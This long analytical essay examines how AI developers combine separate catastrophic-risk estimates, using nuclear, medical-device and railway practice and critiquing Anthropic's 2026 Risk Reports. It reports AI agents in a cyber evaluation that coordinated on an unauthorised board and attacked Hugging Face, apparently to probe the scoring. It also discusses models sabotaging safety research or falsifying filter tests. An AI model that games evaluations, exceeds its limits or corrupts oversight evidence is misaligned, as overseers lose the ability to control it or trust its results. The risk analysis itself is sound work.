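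There may be no exchange rate between two kinds of harm. Suppose a chief executive compares release A, which would cause 20 expected deaths, with release B, which would damage trust in elections, and cannot say that either is worse. Engineers then reduce A's expected deaths to 19, and she still cannot say which is worse. If she had regarded the two as equally bad, she would now prefer A, so no pair of numbers on a single scale would represent her view. Philosophers call such harms incommensurable. A supporter of a total could reply that she is merely unsure of the exchange rate, but even then she would have no rate to put into the sum.

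A decision-maker can still make many comparisons between releases without a total number. If one release is worse than another in every domain, it is worse overall. The comparison is hard when a release is worse in one domain and better in another.

If the developer chooses an exchange rate, the total can hide how much depends on it. An expected loss of $500 million from cyberattacks is equivalent to 50 deaths if the developer values a life at $10 million, and to 100 deaths at $5 million. An analyst's choice between these figures may determine whether the company releases the model, even though the chief executive sees only the total.

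A total can also hide differences in uncertainty. Suppose the biology and loss-of-control teams each estimate a yearly risk of 0.3%. The biology team has tested its filters thousands of times and expects to learn little more, but the loss-of-control team is guessing and would learn much more from three months of restricted use. The chief executive might therefore start with a small group of customers whose access she can withdraw. If she saw only the total of 0.6%, she would have no reason to do this. An analyst could calculate the value of waiting, but would have to guess what the company would learn.

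### How medical device makers judge overall risk

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires a manufacturer to evaluate risks both individually and together. The manufacturer first lists the ways a device could hurt someone, estimates the probability and severity of each harm, and reduces the risks that exceed its criteria. It then evaluates the overall residual risk by weighing all the remaining risks together against the benefits of using the device as intended.

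According to the standard's explanatory notes, the overall risk can be unacceptable even when every individual risk is acceptable, especially for complex devices with many risks. An infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a vein, might give too large a dose, cause an infection or fail to sound an alarm. Engineers might add a warning for each danger and find each warning adequate. But a nurse who receives forty warnings in a shift may start to ignore them, and the engineers would notice this problem only if they considered the warnings together.

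ISO 14971 lets the manufacturer choose how to judge overall risk and does not require it to add up probabilities. The companion guidance, ISO/TR 24971, suggests several methods, including comparison with similar devices and review by specialists who know how people use such devices. The manufacturer must record its method and its criteria for acceptable overall risk in its risk management plan. If the device does not meet the criteria, the manufacturer can add protection, change the design or narrow the intended use. If it does, the manufacturer must tell users about the significant risks that remain, and must reconsider its decision if experience with the device shows that the overall risk is no longer acceptable.

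This is the best precedent for an overall judgement, but the device maker has an easier task. A pump has an intended use, and the patient who might be harmed by a fault is usually the one who needs the drug. If someone starts a pandemic with an AI model's help, the people who die may never have used the model. The chief executive therefore has to weigh one group's benefits against another group's risks, and ISO 14971 gives little guidance on how to do that.

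### Comparing a new system with an old one

French railway engineers use the "globally at least equivalent" principle, which requires a new or modified transport system to be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. This avoids setting an absolute limit. "Globally" refers to the system as a whole, so engineers can accept more risk in one part if they reduce it by at least as much elsewhere.

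Suppose an old metro line averages four deaths from platform falls and one from collisions per decade. A driverless replacement with platform doors would average 0.5 deaths from falls and two from collisions. Collision deaths would double, but the new line would pass because total deaths would drop from 5 to 2.5.

The metro engineers can add up deaths. An AI developer could apply the principle without a common unit if its new model were no riskier than the old one in any domain. But a more capable model will often be riskier in at least one, and then someone has to judge whether lower risks elsewhere make up for it. If the developer keeps the old model on sale, the new model's risk adds to the old risk instead of replacing it. And if the old model was too dangerous, an equally dangerous successor is also unacceptable.

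Repeated comparisons can also let risk grow gradually. If estimates are too rough to distinguish a 10% increase from no change, each model could be judged equivalent to the one before it, yet after ten generations the risk could be about 2.6 times the original.

### Combining verbal ratings

*A global scale comparison of risk aggregation in AI assessment frameworks* (Schmitz et al., 2024) compares how existing frameworks combine risks such as unreliability, unfairness and poor data protection into an overall assessment. It pays particular attention to trade-offs between these risks. For example, a highly accurate system may reproduce unfair patterns in its data, or be too complex for anyone to explain its results. The paper examines how each framework defines risk, how far it quantifies risk, how it allows for the context of use, and what instructions it gives evaluators.

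The way risks are combined can change which of two systems looks more dangerous. In the invented example below, model A has one "medium" risk and three "very low" risks, while model B has four "low" risks. In the last three rows, "very low" scores one, and each step up the scale multiplies the score by two, three or ten.

| Method | Model A | Model B | Riskier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the worst rating | Medium | Low | A |
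| Take the most common rating | Very low | Low | B |
| Add scores, each step worth 2 times as much | 7 | 8 | B |
| Add scores, each step worth 3 times as much | 12 | 12 | Neither |
| Add scores, each step worth 10 times as much | 103 | 40 | A |

Someone making an overall judgement also has to decide whether one medium risk is worse than four low ones. Her advantage over a fixed formula is that she can ask which harm each rating refers to. She may learn that the "medium" risk concerns a power cut lasting a few hours, while two of the "low" risks concern pandemics.

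### What the EU's code of practice requires

Measure 4.1 of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers that sign the code to explain how they will decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable. For each systemic risk they identify, they define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities and, if they choose, its tendencies or risk estimates. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. Developers may use other criteria for a risk that tiers do not suit, unless it is one of the four risks the code specifies: loss of control, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

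The developer must then describe and justify how it will use these tiers or criteria to determine whether each systemic risk, and the overall systemic risk, is acceptable. A signatory therefore cannot ignore the overall risk, but the code doesn't prescribe a formula, a common unit or a maximum total. The developer could add up probabilities, take the worst rating or make a reasoned judgement.

Developers must also include a safety margin that suits the risk. The margin has to allow for changes and uncertainties in the sources of risk (for example, a model may become more capable after testing), in the assessment (for example, tests may fail to bring out the model's full abilities) and in the safeguards (users may find ways around them). The code doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

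If a developer relies on generous margins for each risk to show that the overall risk is also acceptable, it is using each margin for two purposes. A margin that absorbs a team's underestimate of its own risk is no longer available to keep the total down.

### Anthropic's February 2026 report

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, in version 3.0 of its safety policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the new Risk Reports, which include an overall assessment of risk, as partial compensation for this and other changes. The overall judgement therefore has to partly replace a fixed rule.

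Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers all the company's models, including those that only its staff use, and rates four categories of catastrophic risk.

| Category | What could happen | February rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | An AI model misuses its access inside an organisation in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development (R&D) | AI speeds up research so much that it upsets the balance of power or, if the AI has dangerous goals, causes a catastrophe | Very low |
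| Non-novel chemical and biological weapons | Individuals or small groups with few resources obtain known types of weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Better-resourced groups create and use weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic supports each rating with an argument. For sabotage, it argues that its most capable model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, had no consistent dangerous goals and was not good enough at deception to invalidate the tests. It then goes through eight ways sabotage might happen. For known weapons, it relies mainly on safeguards, including using filters to block dangerous exchanges and rewarding people who find ways around the filters. For novel weapons, it relies on the model's limited abilities. In each category, Anthropic considers both how much it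 adds to the risk from other developers and how much risk there would be if all developers had similar models and practices.

The overall assessment, in section 6.3, is only two sentences long. In the first, Anthropic states that "risks are low for each of our priority threat models", with the caveat that its work may speed up other developers, who may have weaker safeguards. It may do this, for example, by showing that AI is profitable or by giving them a model to copy. Anthropic calls this effect difficult to analyse and does not rate it. In the second, it concludes that its development and deployment so far "pass a societal cost-benefit test" because they keep the company in a position to do beneficial things.

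Section 6.3 lists the ratings without combining them. Anthropic calls the risk "low for each" of four categories but makes no claim about their joint size. The word "low" also omits detail from Anthropic's own table, where two categories are rated "very low but not negligible", one is rated "very low", and one has "substantial uncertainty".

Anthropic describes the benefits at more length in the previous section, arguing that a leading AI company can promote especially useful applications, develop safety practices that competitors might adopt, and inform the public about AI. Its examples include discounts of 70–75% for nonprofits and tools for searching scientific literature, which more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous 28 days. Anthropic doesn't estimate how much good these activities do or compare them with a specific amount of risk.

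It may still be sound to infer a favourable balance from four low risks, because nobody would need to add them up carefully if all four were tiny. But the argument needs at least a rough upper limit on what "low" means, and Anthropic does not give one.

In an appendix on how it chooses which threats to study, the company says it sometimes roughly estimates the expected damages from all harms combined. It uses these estimates to set priorities, not to decide whether the total is acceptable. On the web page for its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) says that Risk Reports "quantify risk", although the ratings in the February table are all verbal.

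Because Anthropic published its reasoning, outsiders could examine it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the "very low" rating for automated R&D rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this rating. It criticised the survey's size and wording and objected that research could speed up substantially before AI had fully automated it. This favours written judgements, because a bare probability would have given METR much less to check. But METR was disputing the argument for one rating, and readers cannot tell from its review whether a higher rating for automated R&D would have changed Anthropic's overall conclusion.

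### What changed in August

Anthropic published its second report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. It renamed the sabotage category "misalignment in high-stakes settings" and raised the rating from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic thought its detailed arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. The rating rose even though the category had narrowed in one respect. It included innocent mistakes by a model in high-stakes situations in February but, according to thezvi, not in August.

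The rating for known chemical and biological weapons also rose to "low", and Anthropic applied this change to its February assessment too. It had discovered that some conversations with contractors had bypassed its biological filters because they were labelled "internal use". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that this had gone on for eleven months. About 50,000 people were involved, according to thezvi, and Anthropic worried mainly that it might have missed similar gaps elsewhere.

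The rating for automated R&D rose from "very low" in the February table to "low" in August. Anthropic was less confident in the new rating because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models (Benzinga, 2026). ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) counts only two changed ratings and describes this one as staying at "low". That matches section 6.3, where Anthropic had called every risk low, but not the February table. The rating for novel weapons stayed at "low".

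So three of the four ratings were higher than in the original February table, but Anthropic's overall determination was still that its work passed the cost-benefit test. That could be reasonable if the benefits had grown or if "low" is still far from unacceptable. Anthropic would also have reached the same conclusion if it simply took the worst rating, as Meta does, because the worst rating was "low" in both reports.

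Anthropic has revised its rating for known weapons, and now thinks that this risk, which it weighed in February, was greater than it had realised. Analysts at the Paks nuclear plant could put a corrected figure for floods into the total and check whether the plant still met its criterion. Anthropic didn't calculate a total in February, so outsiders have to take the company's word that the correction would have made no difference to its judgement.

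### Whether an outsider can tell what would lead to refusal

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, July version) requires the company to give an overall risk assessment and explain whether the benefits justify the risks, but it contains no method for doing either. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can request an outside review. The board and the Trust have to approve the report only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks.

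Outsiders can infer only a small part of Anthropic's rule from the two published decisions. If its scale had four levels, from "very low" to "high", the ratings for four risk categories could combine in 256 ways. Anthropic accepted four "low" ratings in August, so it should also accept any combination of "low" and "very low" if the benefits are the same. That accounts for 16 combinations. For the other 240, outsiders don't know whether one "medium" would be enough for refusal or whether Anthropic would tolerate three.

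The words have no fixed meaning either. thezvi points out that Anthropic doesn't strictly define the difference between "very low", "low" and "medium"; thezvi would be inclined to call the misalignment risk "medium". thezvi reports one numerical clue from the August report, Anthropic's estimate that the chance of a catastrophe from novel biological weapons is between one in 20,000 and one in 50 per decade. The top of this range is 0.2% per year, 400 times the bottom. These figures are for the catastrophe, not the part Anthropic's models would contribute, so they don't define "low". But they show how wide a range of probabilities the company may have in mind when it uses the word.

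Weighing the benefits makes a refusal to deploy even harder to predict. In February, Anthropic wrote that it might have to rely more on its account of the benefits if the risks rose. This is consistent with a cost-benefit test, in which a greater benefit can justify a greater risk. But the company's estimate of the good it can do may grow as it becomes more influential, and it profits from the activity it is judging. The policy also sets no level of risk that would be unacceptable whatever the benefits.

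Outsiders can see that Anthropic sometimes holds back, but they can't predict from the four ratings when it will. Axios reported that Anthropic had no plans to release its internal "Model 2", which is somewhat more capable than its public models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes restraint as a series of decisions that put safety before speed when the two conflict. The company also promises in its policy to delay development if it is clearly ahead of its competitors with a model that could automate AI research and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But this promise depends on the company's lead as well as on the danger, and it lapses if Anthropic no longer believes that its lead is significant.

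A defender could answer that courts also reach verdicts without numbers. No legal system gives a probability for "beyond reasonable doubt", and few people want judges to replace the phrase with a figure such as 97%. However, courts have precedents from both convictions and acquittals, and a higher court can overturn their decisions. Anthropic's reports contain two acceptances and no refusals, and the people who make the decision work for the company.

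A developer could make its judgement easier to predict without calculating a total. Following ISO 14971, it could write down its criteria in advance. It might state that it would not release a model with any "high" rating or two "medium" ratings, and describe an example of each level in every domain. It could also ask outside reviewers to decide a set of invented cases and publish any on which they disagreed with its executives. If it later released a model against its own criteria, everyone could see the exception and ask why.

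## Whether the risk domains are really separate

Each of the imagined developer's teams assesses one domain, with its own safeguards and its own risk figure. But one event can cause harm in several domains, harm in one domain can make harm in another more likely, and some scenarios belong to two domains or to none. Some of these links barely change the chance of at least one catastrophe but make it far more likely that several will happen together.

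### One theft, several kinds of harm

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. Anyone who copies them and has enough computing power can run the model. The developer's filters and account monitoring run on its own servers, so they can't stop someone who uses a stolen copy. A skilled thief can also retrain the copy until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. One theft can therefore remove the safeguards against biological, chemical and cyber misuse at the same time.

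In its February 2026 report, Anthropic listed controls to prevent theft among its protections against known chemical and biological weapons. These controls also protect any other domain where a company relies on filters.

Suppose the biology, chemical and cyber teams each report a yearly risk of 0.25%. If the three risks are independent, two catastrophes will almost never happen in the same year. Now suppose there is a 0.2% yearly chance of theft, and that after a theft each kind of catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening within the year. Theft then accounts for 0.1 percentage points of the risk in each domain and ordinary misuse for the other 0.15, so every team still reports 0.25%.

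| Yearly figure | Independent risks | Risks partly due to theft |
|---|---|---|
| Risk in each domain | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| At least one catastrophe | 0.75% | 0.62% |
| Two or more | 0.002% | 0.10% |
| All three | 0.000002% | 0.025% |
| Expected number of catastrophes | 0.0075 | 0.0075 |

With theft as a common cause, the chance of at least one catastrophe is lower, because more of the catastrophes fall in the same years. But the chance of two or more is over fifty times higher. A developer that accepted up to a 0.7% chance of at least one catastrophe would reject the model in the first column and release the one in the second. It might regret this if hospitals and governments could cope with one disaster but not with three.

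This comparison assumes that the teams included theft in their estimates. If each team instead left theft to the security department and reported only the 0.25% risk from ordinary misuse, the true risk in each domain would be 0.35%. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 0.92%, but the three reports would add up to only 0.75%. Adding the estimates therefore overstates the total risk if every team has counted a common cause, and can understate it if no team has.

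A theft also differs from a new way around a filter because the developer can't repair a stolen copy. The copy could still be in use years later, so an estimate that covers only the year of the theft leaves out part of the harm.

### What nuclear analysts learned from Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and a tsunami struck Fukushima Daiichi, a Japanese nuclear plant with six reactors, and three of the reactors suffered core damage (Miura, Soga and Higo, 2024, *Proposal of an evaluation framework for seismic level 1 multi-unit PRA*). Until then, analysts had mostly studied one reactor at a time. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency draws two lessons in its report *Status of Site-Level (Including Multi-Unit) Probabilistic Safety Assessment Developments*. Reactors and fuel stores on one site can affect each other during an accident, and simultaneous accidents can overstretch shared equipment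 and emergency resources.

Engineers can now follow IAEA's *Multi-unit Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2023), which sets out a method for analysing accidents that involve more than one reactor. The NRC has also studied an American plant with two nearly identical reactors. Cooper, Sancaktar and colleagues (2025), in *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project*, explain that adding the two core damage frequencies counts every double accident twice. The frequency of damage to at least one core is therefore

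unit 1 + unit 2 − both together.

In *NRC-RES’ Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*, Cooper and Kuritzky (2026) put the frequency of core damage at 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ per year of operation for a single reactor and 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ for both together. Adding the two single-reactor frequencies gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ for the site, and subtracting the overlap lowers that by about 5%, to 2.37 × 10⁻⁴. But if the reactors were independent, both would suffer core damage in the same year only about once in 64 million years. The NRC estimates once in 77,000 years, about 800 times as often.

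That estimate is probably too high. The analysts had little data on failures that affect two reactors, so they chose cautious values. For most groups of identical parts, they assumed that a failure at one reactor had a 20% chance of also happening at the other. They also modelled the plant as it was in 2012, without later improvements. But a tenth of their figure would still be 80 times the figure obtained by assuming the reactors fail independently.

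Earthquakes cause about 53% of the accidents that damage both reactor cores. In the strongest earthquakes, the frequency of damage to both cores is 90% to 100% of the frequency for a single reactor, but for wind it is less than 1%. An AI developer would also be wrong to use a single figure for the link between biology and cyber risks, because the link depends on what goes wrong. Theft of the model might expose both domains completely, while a trick that defeats one biology filter might have no effect on cyber.

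The NRC team searched for eight kinds of link between the parts of the site. The table pairs five of them with possible counterparts in AI.

| Kind of link | Example at the nuclear plant | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| One initiating event | Loss of outside power | Theft of the weights |
| Shared equipment | Portable pumps | One filter for biological and cyber requests |
| Identical components | A pump of the same type at each reactor | Separate filters trained on the same data |
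| People and organisation | Common training and procedures | One team that handles every incident |
| Spread from one part to another | A fire that starts at one reactor and reaches the other | A cyberattack that exposes the weights |

Some links can reduce risk. Cooper and Kuritzky note that analysts generally expect common training and procedures to do so. But shared resources can be a weakness in an emergency. After one type of strong earthquake, the fuel pools would need emergency measures within about 10 hours and the reactors within about 22, and both would depend on the same portable pumps, water tanks and operators. An AI developer's incident team could face the same problem after a theft if each domain's safety case assumed the team would be free to deal with that domain.

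### When one hazard makes another more likely

An earthquake can break a dam upstream of a nuclear plant and flood the site. IAEA's *Consideration of External Hazards in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* calls this an induced hazard, because the first event creates the conditions for the second. Sabotage by an AI model, one of the four risks in Anthropic's February table, could likewise create the conditions for another harm, for instance if a model altered the results of safety research.

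Anthropic gives priority to the versions of this threat that could make another catastrophe much more likely. It gives the example of a proportional increase of 50% or more in the chance of a catastrophe like those it discusses under automated R&D. This figure illustrates the scale of harm that concerns the company and is not an estimate of what its models are doing now. Anthropic adds that a 50% increase would make the expected harm from sabotage about half that from the catastrophes themselves.

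To include sabotage in a total, a developer has to combine the chance that it happens with its effect. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe in one domain is c without sabotage and m × c with it, and the chance of sabotage is s. The overall chance is then

(1 − s) × c + s × m × c = c × [1 + s × (m − 1)].

If a biology risk is 0.25% without sabotage and sabotage multiplies it by 1.5, the risk with sabotage is 0.375%. The developer can't simply add that figure to the total, because it applies only if sabotage happens. With an invented 10% chance of sabotage, the overall biology risk is 0.2625%, of which sabotage contributes 0.0125 percentage points. If sabotage were certain, it would contribute 0.125 points, half of the original risk, as in Anthropic's example.

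If the sabotage weakened research that all four teams rely on, it would raise every domain's risk by the same proportion. If each domain were exactly at its limit of 0.25%, a 5% increase would raise the total from 1% to 1.05%, over the developer's tolerance. Each domain would also be slightly over its own limit, but a team that had assumed no sabotage would still report a pass.

A small chance of sabotage matters more if the multiplier is large. With a multiplier of 20, a 10% chance of sabotage would nearly triple the risk. The multiplier is also very hard to estimate, because sabotage could corrupt the evidence used to estimate it. If a model had falsified the tests of the biology filters, the team might believe the filters stopped 98% of attacks when they stopped only 80%.

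Links between hazards can also be minor. In *Assessing the Impact of Combined External Events*, Siklossy, Bareith and colleagues (2022) started with 666 pairs of external hazards at the Paks plant. They asked whether one hazard could trigger the other, both could share a root cause, or the two could only coincide by chance. They dropped pairs that could not occur together, that were no worse than the stronger hazard alone, or that the existing analysis already covered. They had to calculate the risk for only two combinations: an earthquake in very hot weather, and strong wind with heavy snow.

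Together these added about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per year to the core damage frequency, roughly 1% of the contribution from single external hazards other than earthquakes. The estimate for earthquakes in hot weather depended on expert judgement. Shifting the experts' figures by one degree Celsius doubled or halved the estimate, but even the doubled figure was small.

The search was still worthwhile, because it showed how two moderate events could together cause damage that neither would cause alone. A moderate earthquake could disable the plant's ventilation, and vital equipment could then overheat on a fairly hot day. In the same way, an AI model might fall below the thresholds for both cyberattack and manipulation, yet be able to trick an employee into revealing a password and then use it to break in. A developer with twelve threat scenarios, as Meta has, would need to check only 66 pairs. It should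 not assume that the results will be as reassuring as at Paks, since attackers can combine two abilities deliberately, while an earthquake and hot weather coincide only by chance.

### One scenario in two domains or in none

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing the agents for cyber skills at the time. It published a technical report on the incident in August, and METR published an independent investigation.

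METR found that about 1,200 agents supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

The incident seems to belong to cyber risk because the harm was a break-in at a real company. It is also a case of loss of control, because nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face and they had acted outside the limits of the test. A cyber team that estimates risk by multiplying the number of criminal groups by their chance of success will leave out an attack that no criminal started. A loss-of-control team might also leave out the incident if it looks only for models that pursue lasting aims of their own or try to escape permanently.

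Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack is 0.2% from criminals and 0.1% from AI agents acting without permission, and other forms of loss of control add a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. The true total is then about 0.4%.

| Who counts unauthorised attacks by agents | Cyber risk | Loss-of-control risk | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cyber team | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| The loss-of-control team | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
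| Both teams | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Neither team | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Counting a risk in two domains errs on the safe side, but leaving it out of every domain makes the sum too low. Where each domain has a limit of 0.25%, whether the cyber domain passes also depends on which category the risk is put in, even though the model is the same in every row.

Under the IAEA's guidance on external hazards, nuclear analysts may drop a hazard from separate study if the definition of another event already includes it. In the IAEA's sample plant, the analysts did not study toxic gas separately because they had included it under transport accidents, chemicals stored on the site and accidents at nearby factories. They recorded this beside the entry for toxic gas, so a reviewer could check that the hazard was still covered.

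An AI developer could keep a similar register and assign each scenario to one team, to avoid counting the same harm twice when adding up the risks. The cyber and loss-of-control teams should both still test their safeguards against a scenario that involves both risks, because the cyber team knows how an intrusion works and the loss-of-control team knows why an agent might start one. Both teams can also use the Hugging Face incident as a reason to raise their estimates, because the same evidence can bear on several risks.

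The register would also need to cover the period before release. The agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so an estimate of the risk from a year of public access would not have covered the incident, no matter how the company had divided the risks into domains.

### What each position has to add

A developer that sets separate limits would need one for each important common cause as well as one for each domain. Google DeepMind already recommends a level of protection against model theft for each critical capability. But if a single theft would increase the risk in three domains, better security would reduce the risk in all three, so the developer may need stronger protection than it would choose for any one of them. It would also have to test pairs of abilities together when each falls just below a threshold.

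A developer with a single numerical limit should count each common cause only once. In the theft example, ordinary misuse contributes about 0.45% to the chance of at least one catastrophe. Theft contributes 0.175% (0.2% × 87.5%), because one theft in eight leads to no catastrophe within the year. If the developer can't work out the overlap, it can use the sum of the domain risks as an upper bound, provided every team has included theft and sabotage. If the developer considers several catastrophes together especially bad, it would need a separate limit on the chance of that outcome.

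Nuclear-style analysis would put theft on the list of initiating events, as the imagined developer did. In the deterministic test, the developer would assume that the theft had happened and ask what still prevented serious harm. If the model had dangerous abilities, there may be nothing left that does, since the filters and monitoring would be gone. The developer would then have to show that theft was very rare or accept that the model had failed the test. In the probabilistic part, one event tree would start with the theft and branch into every misuse domain. IAEA's *Safety Assessment of Nuclear Installations Against Combinations of Hazards* (2026) offers a framework for identifying and grouping combinations of hazards, which analysts could borrow from.

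Whoever makes the overall judgement needs to know how the risks affect each other as well as how each is rated. If they weighed sabotage as a separate item, as it appears in Anthropic's February table, they would miss its effect on the other risks. They could ask each team how its rating would change if someone stole the weights or a model had tampered with the safety research, and publish the answers with the reasons for their decision. If the same theft would raise four ratings from "low" to "high", the decision would depend heavily on the company's security, and outsiders could ask how good that security was.

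## Whether the estimates are good enough to add

A developer could understand every link between its risk domains and still get a misleading total if its teams' estimates were poor or if some teams were more cautious than others. Nuclear analysts have added up risk estimates since the 1970s, and their experience shows what can go wrong.

### Adding pessimistic estimates to realistic ones

Analysts seldom have the time or data to study every hazard in equal depth. For a hazard they know little about, they often assume the worst and report an upper bound. This is harmless if they only compare the bound with that hazard's own limit, because if the upper bound is below the limit, the true risk is too. But if they add the upper bound to realistic estimates for other hazards, it can push the total over its limit and make the other hazards look unimportant.

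Both problems appeared in a pilot study that the IAEA describes. A group of American reactor owners used a framework from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research body, to test a method for combining risks at two nuclear plants. At one plant, the analysts had a rough estimate of how often earthquakes would damage the core. They had no estimate of how often that damage would lead to a large early release, an escape of radioactivity big and fast enough to reach people before they could get away. They assumed that it always would.

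The first two columns come from the pilot. The last shows what the figures would be if only one in ten of these earthquakes caused a large early release. All figures are in events per million years.

| Contributor | Core damage | Large early release, as reported | Large early release, with one in ten for earthquakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires | 54.7 | 5.85 | 5.85 |
| Internal faults | 17.8 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
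| Earthquakes | 7.3 | 7.30 | 0.73 |
| Internal floods | 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total | 81.3 | 14.1 | 7.6 |
| American guideline | 100 | 10 | 10 |

The reported total for large releases is over the guideline, so the operator would have to work harder to justify any change to the plant. Earthquakes seem to cause 52% of the risk. But only about one in nine of the fires that damage the core leads to a large early release. If the proportion were similar for earthquakes, the total would be under the guideline and fires would cause 77% of it. An operator who trusted the reported figures might spend money on earthquake protection when fire protection would reduce the risk more.

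At the other plant, the analysts wanted to know which emergency actions the staff most needed to practise. For each action, they calculated how many times higher the core damage frequency would be if the staff always failed to do it, and they listed the actions whose failure would more than double it. Failing to refill a water tank after a certain kind of pipe rupture would multiply the risk from internal faults by 4.1. But internal faults made up only 22% of the total risk, so the total would rise by a factor of 1.7, and the analysts left the action off the list.

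The analysts considered their estimates for fires, internal floods and tornadoes too high. If the true figures were 40% of those estimates, internal faults would make up a third of the total risk, and the same failure would double that total. The plant therefore added a second rule, which listed any action that multiplied the risk from any single hazard by at least four.

An AI developer could make the same mistake. Suppose the biology team lacks data and reports an upper bound of 0.5%, although its best guess would be 0.1%. The other teams report best guesses of 0.1% for cyber, 0.05% for chemical weapons and 0.2% for loss of control. The total is 0.85%, and biology seems to account for more than half of it. If every team reported its best guess, the total would be 0.45%, and loss of control would be the largest risk. If a new model then doubled the loss-of-control risk, the total of best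 guesses would rise by 44%, but the total that includes the upper bound would rise by only 24%.

Under EPRI's method, analysts add the estimates and also rate how realistic and how uncertain each one is. At the second plant, they rated the earthquake estimate realistic but highly uncertain, and the fire estimate conservative and moderately uncertain. They can then ask how wrong an estimate would have to be to change a decision. For example, after a valve failed a test at the first plant, the analysts put the added chance of core damage at 6 in 100,000. The threshold for a more serious finding was 1 in 100,000. Fires contributed 97% of the added chance, and some of the assumptions about fires were pessimistic, but the fire estimate would have to be about seven times too high for the total to fall below the threshold. The analysts concluded that adding up the hazards had not distorted this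 decision.

Under Canadian guidance, which the IAEA also quotes, analysts should not draw conclusions from a total that exceeds a safety goal until they have investigated how much of it comes from conservative bias. This is sensible, but an organisation that looks for errors only when its total is too high will only revise its totals down. A developer whose total is just under the tolerance should look equally hard for optimistic assumptions.

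### The first reactor total

When the NRC published the *Reactor Safety Study* in 1975, it said in a press release that someone living near a nuclear plant had a one in five billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident. After a congressman expressed misgivings about the study, the NRC asked seven specialists with a wide range of views on nuclear safety to review it.

In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound and recommended using it more widely. But they could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. They were sure that the error bounds were "greatly understated", though they could not say by how much.

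Lewis and colleagues had found errors in both directions. The study ignored the ability of reactor staff to improvise during an accident, and it often used the cautious values that regulators prefer, so it overstated some risks. It may also have missed some accident sequences and underestimated failures with a common cause, which would make the total too low. Errors like these can cancel out, but Lewis and colleagues could not tell which were larger.

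They also doubted the study's conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. Later analyses support this doubt. Earthquakes contribute 34% of the estimated core damage frequency at Paks, and fires contribute 67% at the first American pilot plant, although both shares depend on how cautiously each risk was estimated.

Others thought the study had been too pessimistic. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high, and at worst less than four times too low. It also found that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13. Critics who disagreed about whether the estimates were too high or too low could therefore agree that they were less precise than claimed.

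In January 1979, the NRC told Congress that it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable (Hendrie, 1979). It kept the method, and its staff could still use the study's estimates to compare designs or rank accident sequences if they took the review's criticisms into account. They could not use the estimates as the main basis for a regulatory decision.

### Predicted and observed accidents

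In 1979, operating experience could not show whether the predicted accident frequency was right, because a rare accident can be several times more common than predicted and still not happen for decades. If no accident happens in n years of operation, the data rule out, with 95% confidence, only frequencies above about 3/n per year. The *Reactor Safety Study* predicted one core melt in about 20,000 reactor-years. Showing that core melts were no more frequent than this would have taken about 60,000 reactor-years without one, and the industry had only a few hundred. Frank von Hippel, one of the reviewers, doubted that a PSA could ever show with high confidence that the frequency was well below the upper limit set by experience.

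An accident came sooner than that, at Three Mile Island in March 1979, followed by Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. *Global risk of radioactive fallout after major nuclear reactor accidents* (Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence, 2012) counted four major meltdowns, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, in about 14,500 reactor-years worldwide, or one in 3,625 reactor-years. It left out Three Mile Island, where most of the radioactivity stayed inside the plant. The table shows how the result changes with other ways of counting.

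| Events in 14,500 reactor-years | Number | Reactor-years per event |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged cores at all three plants | 5 | 2,900 |
| Meltdowns at Chernobyl and Fukushima | 4 | 3,625 |
| Accidents, with Fukushima as one | 3 | 4,833 |
| Core melts expected from the *Reactor Safety Study* | 0.7 | 20,000 |

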